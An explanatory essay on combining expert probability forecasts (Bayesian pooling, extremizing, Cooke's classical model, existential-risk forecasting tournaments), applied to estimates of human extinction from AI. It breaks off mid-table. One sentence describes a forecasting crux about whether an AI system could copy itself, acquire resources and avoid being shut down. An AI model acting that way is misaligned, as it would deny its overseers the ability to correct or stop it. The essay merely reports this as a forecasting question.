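*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach to papers by Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in 1974. Morris pointed out that a probability expresses what the expert knows, but that to the decision maker, "the probability assessment is information". She should use it as she would any other evidence, to update her own odds.

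Suppose that the analyst and both experts start from the same probability, called the prior. For the dam it is 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Each engineer learns something and multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio. The analyst never sees the evidence, but she can work backwards. An engineer who moved from 1 to 10 percent moved from odds of 1/99 to odds of 1/9, so her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 11. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, which simplifies to

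combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / prior odds

For the dam, this is (1/9 × 1/9) / (1/99), or about 1.22, which corresponds to a probability of 55 percent. "Independent" here means that a crack is no more common where the ground is soft, both among dams that will fail and among dams that won't. With more than two experts, the analyst multiplies their odds together and divides by the prior odds once for each expert after the first.

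The prior can affect the result more than the experts' answers do. If two experts answer 5 and 10 percent, the product of their odds is 1/171. The table shows the result for four different priors.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio implied by "5 percent" | Likelihood ratio implied by "10 percent" | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.1 | 10% |
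| 1% | 5.2 | 11 | 37% |

If the prior is 50 percent, both experts have found strong evidence that the catastrophe won't happen, and their combined evidence should make them almost sure that it won't. If the prior is 10 percent, the expert who answers 10 has learned nothing that changed her mind, so the analyst should adopt the other expert's 5 percent. If the prior is 1 percent, both have found evidence that the catastrophe is much more likely than they first thought.

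Averaging the log-odds gives 7.1 percent in every row. When the experts' evidence is independent, this is correct only if the prior equals that average, in which case one expert's evidence exactly cancels the other's.

### When both experts have read the same report

Now suppose neither engineer visits the dam. Both read the same report about the crack and answer 10 percent. The second answer adds no evidence to the first, so the combined probability is 10 percent. An analyst who used the formula would count the crack twice and get 55 percent.

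*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) has a similar example with coins. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads, so the probability that it has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, their combined probability is still 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the coin, and both flips were heads, it is 4/5. Each forecaster answers 2/3 in both cases, so no rule that uses only their answers can be right in both.

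Treating shared evidence as separate can lead to very large errors. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1 percent. Five positive results raise it to 99 percent if the tests err independently, but it stays at about 1 percent if all five react to the same harmless substance in the patient's blood.

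Real experts usually share some of their evidence and hold some of it privately. The formula still works if the analyst replaces the prior with the probability based on the shared evidence alone. Suppose both engineers have read about the crack, which takes them from 1 to 10 percent, and each then finds a separate fault with a likelihood ratio of 2. Both answer 18 percent. The analyst should combine their answers using 10 percent as the prior, which gives 31 percent. If she used 1 percent instead, she would get 83 percent because she would be counting the crack twice.

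Hinton had heard Hubinger's figure before he answered the BBC, so his answer is closer to the shared report than to the separate inspections. The same is true of answers from language models that repeat published polls.

Two pieces of evidence can also be more informative together than separately. Suppose a reactor has two valves, each equally likely to be open or closed. The chance of an accident is 20 percent if both are in the same position and zero if they aren't. Two experts each see a different valve. Each answers 10 percent whatever she sees, because the other valve is equally likely to match hers or not. Someone who could see both would answer either 20 percent or zero. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar construct a more general example of this kind to show that the right combined answer can change while the two forecasts stay the same.

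### Why the average of good forecasts is too cautious

According to Lichtendahl and colleagues, Stephen Hora (2004) and Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting (2010) showed that the linear pool (the average of the forecasts) is underconfident. Even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the average tends to be too close to the base rate.

The basket of coins shows why. Suppose someone draws a coin from it 800 times and flips the coin twice each time. One forecaster sees the first flip, and another sees the second. A forecaster who sees heads says the chance that the coin is two-headed is 67 percent, and one who sees tails says it is zero. Both forecasters are calibrated, since two thirds of the coins that each of them sees land heads are two-headed.

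| Flips | Times in 800 | Average forecast | Share of coins with two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 500 | 67% | 80% |
| One heads, one tails | 200 | 33% | 0% |
| Both tails | 100 | 0% | 0% |

When both flips are heads, the forecasts average 67 percent, but the coin has two heads 80 percent of the time. When one flip is heads and the other is tails, the forecasts average 33 percent, but the coin never has two heads. Averaging log-odds correctly gives zero for mixed flips, because one forecaster is certain the coin doesn't have two heads, but it still gives 67 percent when both flips are heads.

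Averaging is still useful because it cancels out random errors in judgement. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied geopolitical forecasting tournaments in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* and found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing this noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets and Bayesian rules, also used more of the information the forecasters had.

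### Extremizing

Many analysts correct for underconfidence by extremizing, which means moving the average further from a starting point. One can derive the correction from the formula for independent evidence. Written in log-odds, that formula takes the distance from the prior to the experts' average and multiplies it by the number of experts. If the experts share all their evidence, the analyst should multiply the distance by 1, which leaves the average where it is. Most panels fall somewhere between these cases, so the general rule is

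log-odds(result) = log-odds(prior) + a × [average log-odds − log-odds(prior)]

where the extremizing factor a lies between 1 and the number of experts. If five experts overlap so much that their evidence is worth that of two independent experts, a is 2.

Analysts often assume a prior of 50 percent, which has log-odds of zero, so they only have to multiply the average log-odds by *a*. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) applies this version to the mean or median of a set of forecasts. If *a* is 2.5, an average of 60 percent becomes 73 percent, and an average of 10 percent becomes 0.4 percent.

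Baron and his co-authors give two explanations for why this helps. First, forecasts near either end of the scale have more room to err toward the middle. If the best possible estimate is 99 percent, a forecaster can overshoot it by at most one point but undershoot it by dozens, so random errors pull the mean down. They affect the median much less. Second, forecasters know they are missing information. Someone with one strong clue might give a high probability if she thought it was the only evidence, but she gives a lower one because other people may know something that points the other way.

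A forecaster's caution is sensible and may keep her calibrated. But a group whose members hold different clues has more information than any one member, so it should be less cautious than its members. If forecasters halve their log-odds to allow for what they don't know, the analyst can undo this by doubling the mean or median of their log-odds.

The choice of starting point matters most when the event is rare. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10 percent of days. Lichtendahl and his co-authors point out that a forecast of 40 percent there is bolder than one of 30 percent, even though it is closer to 50 percent, so they measure extremizing from the base rate. For the two engineers who inspected the dam separately, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 from 50 percent would turn their 10 percent into 0.4 percent, but the right answer is 55 percent.

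### How much to extremize

Choosing the factor without fitting it to past questions requires a model of what each forecaster knows. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar treat all the relevant evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, some pointing toward the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces, adds them up and reports the probability that the whole pool has a positive total. In this model, forecasters differ only because they have seen or used different pieces.

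When the forecasters are otherwise alike, the right factor depends only on how many there are, what fraction of the pool each has seen, and how much of that evidence any two have in common. Suppose five forecasters have each seen 2 percent of the pool. On the model's scale, which is similar to log-odds, the factor is about 5 if their evidence doesn't overlap at all. It falls to 1.7 if any two have half their evidence in common, which removes most of the correction, and to 1.1 if they have nine tenths in common.

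By this reasoning, an analyst should extremize more when a panel is large, diverse and well informed, and less when its members work together or read the same sources. Similarly, the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers and volunteer forecasters who won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, found that the average forecast of a team of its superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Each member knew a great deal, and the members had already shared what they knew.

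The model can estimate the overlap in forecasters' evidence from a single set of answers, because forecasters who are far from 50 percent probably know a lot, and forecasters who are close to one another probably know the same things. This works only if 50 percent is a reasonable starting point. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent would appear to have seen a great deal of evidence, when she may have started from a low number and seen none.

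### When to move toward the base rate

Sometimes the right answer is closer to the base rate than the average is. A small example based on one in the paper by Lichtendahl and his co-authors involves a new lender, about which nobody knows anything. Every default rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so the prior probability that its next loan will default is 50 percent. Someone who has seen some of its past loans should then use the rule

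probability of default = (defaults seen + 1) / (loans seen + 2)

Two experts have each seen two loans, including one that they both saw, which defaulted. The other loan the first expert saw also defaulted, so she answers 3/4, or 75 percent. The other loan the second expert saw was repaid, so he answers 2/4, or 50 percent. Their average is 62.5 percent. Together they have seen two defaults in three different loans, so the right answer is 3/5, or 60 percent. The average is too high because both experts counted the shared default.

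If both privately seen loans had defaulted, both experts would have answered 75 percent and the right answer would have been 4/5, or 80 percent, so the analyst should have extremized. With the same experts and the same overlap in evidence, the average can therefore need correcting in either direction, depending on whether their private evidence agrees.

Lichtendahl and his co-authors tested their method on computer models' forecasts for 1,056,724 mortgages, of which 8.5 percent defaulted, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3 percent were defective. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers several data sets and reports that the best combination was less extreme than the average in 18 to 73 percent of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

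Analysts should also move an average toward 50% if the individual forecasters are overconfident. Baron and his co-authors reported that in later work they found cases where the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme.

### Tests on real questions

In the Good Judgment Project's first year, 1,973 people answered questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Baron and colleagues analysed the 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise. They then found the factor that gave the best (lowest) Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes.

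Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, provides a larger test, with data on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions. The averages below give more weight to recent forecasts.

| Forecasts | Average used | Brier score | Best factor | Brier score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, self-rated experts | Mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Good Judgment, self-rated experts | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
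| Good Judgment, others | Mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Good Judgment, others | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |
| Metaculus | Mean | 0.122 | 1.60 | 0.112 |
| Metaculus | Mean log-odds | 0.116 | 1.55 | 0.111 |

Extremizing helped in every row. In the Good Judgment data, the median needed a smaller factor than the mean, as one would expect if random errors affect only the mean. The self-rated experts' forecasts needed smaller factors than the others', presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. After extremizing, the people who rated themselves less expert scored better.

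An analyst would probably see smaller gains on new questions, because the researchers chose each factor after seeing the outcomes. Unless a set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, some factor other than 1 will improve it in hindsight. Baron and his co-authors also left out one question they considered misleading. Its mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50 percent, so extremizing would have made it worse.

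*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) raises the separate concern that the tournament's scoring rule didn't always reward honest probabilities. The paper concludes that even if the Good Judgment Project gained 10 to 20 percent over its competitors by exploiting this flaw, it would still have won without that gain. But some of the measured benefit of extremizing could come from the same flaw.

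Other tests on questions like the tournament's also favor extremizing. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. It tested a method that averages log-odds and then extremizes, which beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. Estimates of the best extremizing factor ranged from 1.16 to 3.92, so the data supported extremizing but did not settle by how much.

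The partial-information model doesn't need past outcomes to choose a factor. Satopää and colleagues tested it on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered, with about 24 forecasts per question. The model's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the mean log-odds and 0.132 for the mean probability. Using the overall base rate as the forecast for every question would have scored 0.152. The model improved on the base rate by nearly one and a half times as much as the mean probability did, though with so few questions, part of the difference may be luck.

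One can also choose a factor from theory. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), another paper by Neyman and Roughgarden, assumes that an adversary decides what each expert knows, aiming to make the analyst's result as bad as possible. The adversary's only restriction is, roughly, that each additional expert adds less than the one before. The best factor is then about 1.5 for five experts and approaches 1.73 for large groups. The proof concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, so applying it to log-odds is an extrapolation.

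The theoretical factor still worked well on the Metaculus questions. With a starting point of 50 percent, it gave a Brier score of 0.111, as good as the factor fitted in hindsight. With a starting point of 36 percent, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", the score improved to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but the result supports using the base rate as the starting point.

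These tests give very little information about events with probabilities below 5 percent. Of the 123 superforecaster questions, 23 (19 percent) resolved "yes", as did 36 percent of the Metaculus questions. Even if 60 of the superforecaster questions had been about events with a 3 percent chance, only about two of those events would have happened. That result would be only a little more than twice as likely if each event had a 5 percent chance as if each had a 1 percent chance.

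The Brier score makes this worse, because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, lowering a forecast from 5 to 1 percent improves the score by 0.0024, while lowering one from 40 to 25 percent improves it by 0.0975. The fitted factors therefore mostly reflect questions on which forecasters were fairly unsure. The mortgage data contain enough loans to test small probabilities, but the forecasts came from three algorithms trained on the same records, so they are little help in estimating how much evidence human experts share.

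### Catastrophes without an agreed prior

Experts estimating the chance of human extinction have to choose a base rate, whereas forecasters of rain in Phoenix can look one up. The rate would be much lower if they based it on past technologies than if they based it on species that met a cleverer competitor. The table shows how much this choice matters for the two invented panels of five experts, assuming that each expert's evidence is completely separate from the others'.

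| Prior | Agreed panel (all 10%) | Divided panel (0.5, 1, 10, 25 and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 355,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 69% | 27% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The numbers in the top and bottom rows aren't believable, because real experts don't have completely separate evidence. AI researchers read many of the same papers, use the same models and follow the same public arguments. Much of their disagreement probably comes from their starting beliefs and how they interpret this material, rather than from facts that only some of them know. The divided panel's answers also fall on both sides of any prior between 1 and 25 percent, and in that situation the best answer is often less extreme than the average.

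Extremizing may still be justified, because the experts surely have some separate evidence. A researcher inside an AI company sees models that others can't test, and a computer security specialist knows about weaknesses that most AI researchers don't. Leaving the average alone is the same as using a factor of 1, which is correct only if their evidence overlaps completely or cancels out. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that, in their model, slight extremizing is more likely to improve an average than to harm it whenever some forecasters know more than others. An analyst who can't measure the overlap could use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which they designed for that situation.

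An extremizing factor is useless without a starting point. Suppose an analyst applies a factor of 1.73 to the median of 10 percent from AI Impacts' latest survey. The result is 2.2 percent if she measures from a prior of 50 percent, but 39 percent if she measures from 1 percent. The proof about small amounts of extremizing doesn't help her choose, because its model assumes a prior of 50 percent. Few people would defend that prior for human extinction, and the experts have not agreed on another.

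This objection seems decisive for the surveys that exist now. Without a defensible prior, an extremized figure mainly reflects the prior the analyst chose, so she would do better to publish the plain average. If she does extremize, she should show the results for several priors.

Future surveys could collect some of the missing information. Baron and his co-authors suggest asking forecasters how likely they would be to answer correctly if they had all the available evidence, or what proportion of other people's information they already have. A survey could also ask each expert what probability she started with and what changed her mind.

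An expert's prior can change what we should infer from her answer. Suppose one expert started at 0.5 percent and now answers 5 percent, while another started at 30 percent and now answers 10 percent. The expert with the lower answer has found evidence for a catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and the other has found evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.26. If their evidence is independent, an analyst whose own prior is 5 percent should multiply her odds by both ratios, which gives a probability of 12.5 percent, higher than either expert's answer.

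## Giving more weight to experts with a better record

An analyst who doesn't know what evidence the experts hold can still check how well they have judged other things. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so she has to rely on test questions she sets or on forecasts about the next few years. If the experts who do best on these also give the best estimates of catastrophe, their estimates should get more weight.

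### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by their record is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published with colleagues in 1988. He named it after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can reject. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the procedure.

The analyst first collects test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For a panel on food poisoning, she might ask about salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces, if the figures appear only in confidential reports. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.

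Experts answer each question with three numbers. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 30, a 50 percent chance that it is below 50, and a 95 percent chance that it is below 70.

The calibration score measures how well the true values match these percentages. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values fall below her lowest number, 45 percent between the lowest and the middle one, 45 percent between the middle and the highest, and 5 percent above the highest. The analyst counts the actual shares, s₁ to s₄, over M questions and calculates

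D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge from what they should be. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. It compares the expert's answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over all plausible values. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that the four intervals cover, the score is

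0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Narrower ranges usually score higher. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

Finally, she multiplies each expert's two scores. She gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and weights the others in proportion to their products. She usually tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of the two scores on the test questions.

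This invented example has three experts, ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05. For simplicity, each expert's ranges are all the same width.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Typical answer | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 52% |
| Ben | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 42, 50, 58 | 1.34 | 0.42 | 48% |
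| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 48, 50, 52 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0% |

Anna's 0.83 is the best possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a question to fall into some intervals. Ben misses a little more often but gives narrower ranges, so he gets almost the same weight. Carla's ranges should contain nine of the ten true values but contain only four. Even without the cut-off, she would get only 0.5 percent of the weight, because her calibration score is hundreds of times lower than Anna's, while her information score is less than five times higher.

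Suppose the panel then estimates sea level rise from a melting ice sheet, and Anna, Ben and Carla give probabilities of 12, 4 and 0.1 percent to a rise that would flood a certain city. The weighted average is 8.2 percent and the plain average is 5.4 percent, so leaving out an overconfident expert has increased the estimated risk.

The method can't be applied directly to a question such as "what is the probability of extinction?", because it needs a quantity with a range. Cooke also proposed a version for probabilities of events, but Hanea and Nane report that few people have used it and that it requires many more test questions.

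### Tests against equal weights

Most experts' probabilities need some correction. Hanea and Nane examined the calibration scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006 and found that 73 percent scored below 0.05, low enough that statisticians would ordinarily reject the claim that they were calibrated. Only 6.7 percent of 222 combined forecasts scored that low. A third of these forecasts weighted the experts equally, and they rarely scored below 0.05 where a performance-weighted forecast scored above it, so much of the improvement comes from combining experts rather than from weighting them by performance.

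Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in all but one study. That result is too favorable to performance weights, because the analysts tested them on the same questions they had used to fit them.

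Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80 percent of each study's test questions, scored the forecasts on the other 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. Their average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

All of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but only about three quarters of the calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since calibration scores on a single panel often differ by factors of thousands. The loss is still a reason for caution about catastrophes, because a range that is too narrow can miss the extreme outcomes that matter.

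Other researchers had found weaker results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem in 2008, removed one question at a time and tested whether weights based on the rest predicted it well. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

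Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favor the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast becomes 68 percent heads, leaving only 32 percent for the tail she removed. The same thing happens whichever toss she removes, so performance weighting looks worse than it is.

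The bias is real, but Cooke was testing his own method, and he and Colson introduced the 80 percent rule in the same paper. If they had averaged over training sets of all sizes, performance weights would have won in 23 of the 33 studies. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 2 percent of the time. Adding 40 older studies brings the total to 54 wins out of 73. This is good evidence that past performance predicts performance on similar questions, though the gain for any one panel is uncertain.

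The calibration score is also a crude basis for weights. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges on ten questions and differ only in four middle numbers, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert gets the lower score, 0.39 against 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the middle number as falling below it. Hanea and Nane warn against treating such a difference as a difference in skill, but the weights depend on these scores.

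Searching for the best cut-off often leaves one expert with all the weight. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted forecast has the same scores as the best single expert. The seismic committee of the 1990s worried that one expert could dominate an average by giving an extreme answer, whereas here an expert can dominate by doing well on about ten test questions. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still help, because their answers define the plausible range, and that removing them can make the combined forecast worse.

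### A panel on melting ice sheets

A study in *Nature Climate Change* applied the model to ice sheets, whose melting could flood coastal cities. Ten experts answered 11 test questions. The analysts let each expert's weight vary from question to question, giving her more weight where her ranges were narrower. After they chose the best cut-off, only two of the ten experts had any weight.

On the test questions, the weighted forecast was twice as informative as an equally weighted one (1.04 against 0.52) and slightly better calibrated (0.62 against 0.49). But when Colson and Cooke ran a cross-validation using a single weight for each expert and held back a fifth of the questions, performance weights scored 12 percent lower than equal weights. They suggest that analysts might choose equal weights when this happens, which seems right for this panel.

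Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal later reanalysed expert estimates of sea-level rise by averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities. The two methods can give very different probabilities for extreme outcomes. Suppose one expert spreads her probability evenly between 0 and 1 metre and another spreads hers evenly between 2 and 3 metres. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50 percent chance of more than 2 metres. Averaging the percentiles gives a forecast between 1 and 2 metres, which both experts consider impossible, and no chance of more than 2. Averaging percentiles failed the 5 percent test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies.

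Combining experts' full ranges helps even when the goal is a single best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the median of a performance-weighted forecast was 43 percent better than the average of the experts' own medians. With equal weights it was 29 percent better, so about two thirds of the gain was possible without scoring experts on test questions.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

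Studies of ice sheets and food poisoning can draw test questions from the same field. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried something similar for human extinction, asking the same people about the near and the distant future. It ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up of either superforecasters or specialists. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so both groups had a reason to produce their best arguments.

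The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that nobody knows which short-term events are good stand-ins for distant ones. They proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. They hoped that forecasters would find it easiest to predict a careful group's answer by thinking carefully about the question themselves.

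The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent among the specialists and 0.4 percent among the superforecasters. The groups were proportionally closer on a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which the specialists put at 20 percent and the superforecasters at 9 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed all the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed when there was little risk that events would prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated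 how worried other people were.

That explanation may be correct, but different priors could also have produced the stalemate. Either way, an analyst shouldn't treat the two groups' answers as separate evidence, because by the end each group had heard much of what the other knew.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute made another attempt with fewer people, whose views were further apart. It recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, these figures show how far apart informed people can be but don't represent specialists or superforecasters in general.

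Participants worked together to find cruxes, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as questions that would be settled by 2030 and were expected to change participants' beliefs the most. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

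This is partly because a coherent person's present probability is the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent can therefore think there is at most a 1.2 percent chance that new evidence will raise her probability to 10 percent, because 1.2 percent of 10 percent is 0.12 percent. For nearly every question whose answer could persuade her, she must think that answer very unlikely.

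The groups did not move much towards each other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later described the project as an exploration of the limits of such collaborations. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that unequal access to information could not explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to opposing arguments would then have had a greater effect. The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent.

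The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters in a separate panel gave a somewhat higher probability than experts to AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The large disagreement between the two groups is about whether such harm could grow until it ended humanity this century.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

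By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three are about scores on standard tests, and the fourth is about AI achieving gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

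| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results followed from language models improving faster than most people expected, so they aren't independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favor of the specialists. The evidence that the specialists understood the pace of AI progress better is closer to what a single row provides, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

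The superforecasters were more accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $4.50, and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. They were more accurate about AI, where change was rapid, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow.

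Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

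The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction. The correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero. With 169 people, a strong relationship would probably have shown up, but a modest one might have been missed because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly.

### Does the skill carry over to extinction?

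One argument for favoring superforecasters is that skill persists from one set of questions to another. Cooke's panels provide evidence of this, as does the Good Judgment Project, which succeeded with the top 2 percent of its participants and effectively gave the rest zero weight. Good forecasters look for base rates and distrust vivid stories. These habits should help in forecasting extinction, where base rates are hard to choose and vivid stories are common.

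According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is some evidence for the superforecasters' view if predicting others is a sign of good judgement, but a person whose opinion is close to the average can predict the average simply by assuming that others agree with her. Participants with high estimates were further from most of the others, so they would have done worse at this task even if they were right about the risk.

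The case against transfer is that forecasters can do well on short-term questions by expecting little change. Most things don't change much in a year or two, which is partly why the no-change rule did so well. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to every dramatic event, whatever the evidence, will have a good record as long as such events are rare, but that record won't show whether she would recognise the approach of one. A catastrophe is an extreme change, and only a forecaster who sometimes predicts change for good reasons could foresee it.

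Even in ordinary cases, Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that someone who performs well at one kind of task will perform well at another, and they insist that test questions have the same format as the real ones. In two studies, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the relationships between those quantities. Those two tasks are much more alike than forecasting a benchmark score three years ahead and forecasting extinction by 2100.

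Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors, who include Philip Tetlock, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. Their caution matters a good deal because Tetlock's research established the value of superforecasters.

Skill at short-term forecasting probably carries over to some parts of the problem. A forecast of extinction from AI depends on how soon very capable systems arrive, whether people can control them, and what happens if they can't. Short-term questions can test judgement about when such systems will arrive, and specialists have done better on these so far. Questions about smaller failures can partly test judgement about control. Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens if people can't control such systems. An analyst could therefore use track records to weight forecasts for the first two steps and rely on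 argument for the third.

More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. The specialists gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. A "yes" would favor the specialists by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Neither answer would directly test either group's beliefs about extinction.

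### Moving the weight from one group to the other

Choosing whom to trust can matter more than choosing between the linear and the logarithmic pool. The table combines the two medians from the tournament and, separately, the two from the later collaboration.

| Weight on the more worried group | Tournament, linear pool | Tournament, logarithmic pool | Collaboration, linear pool | Collaboration, logarithmic pool |
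|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% | 20% | 20% |
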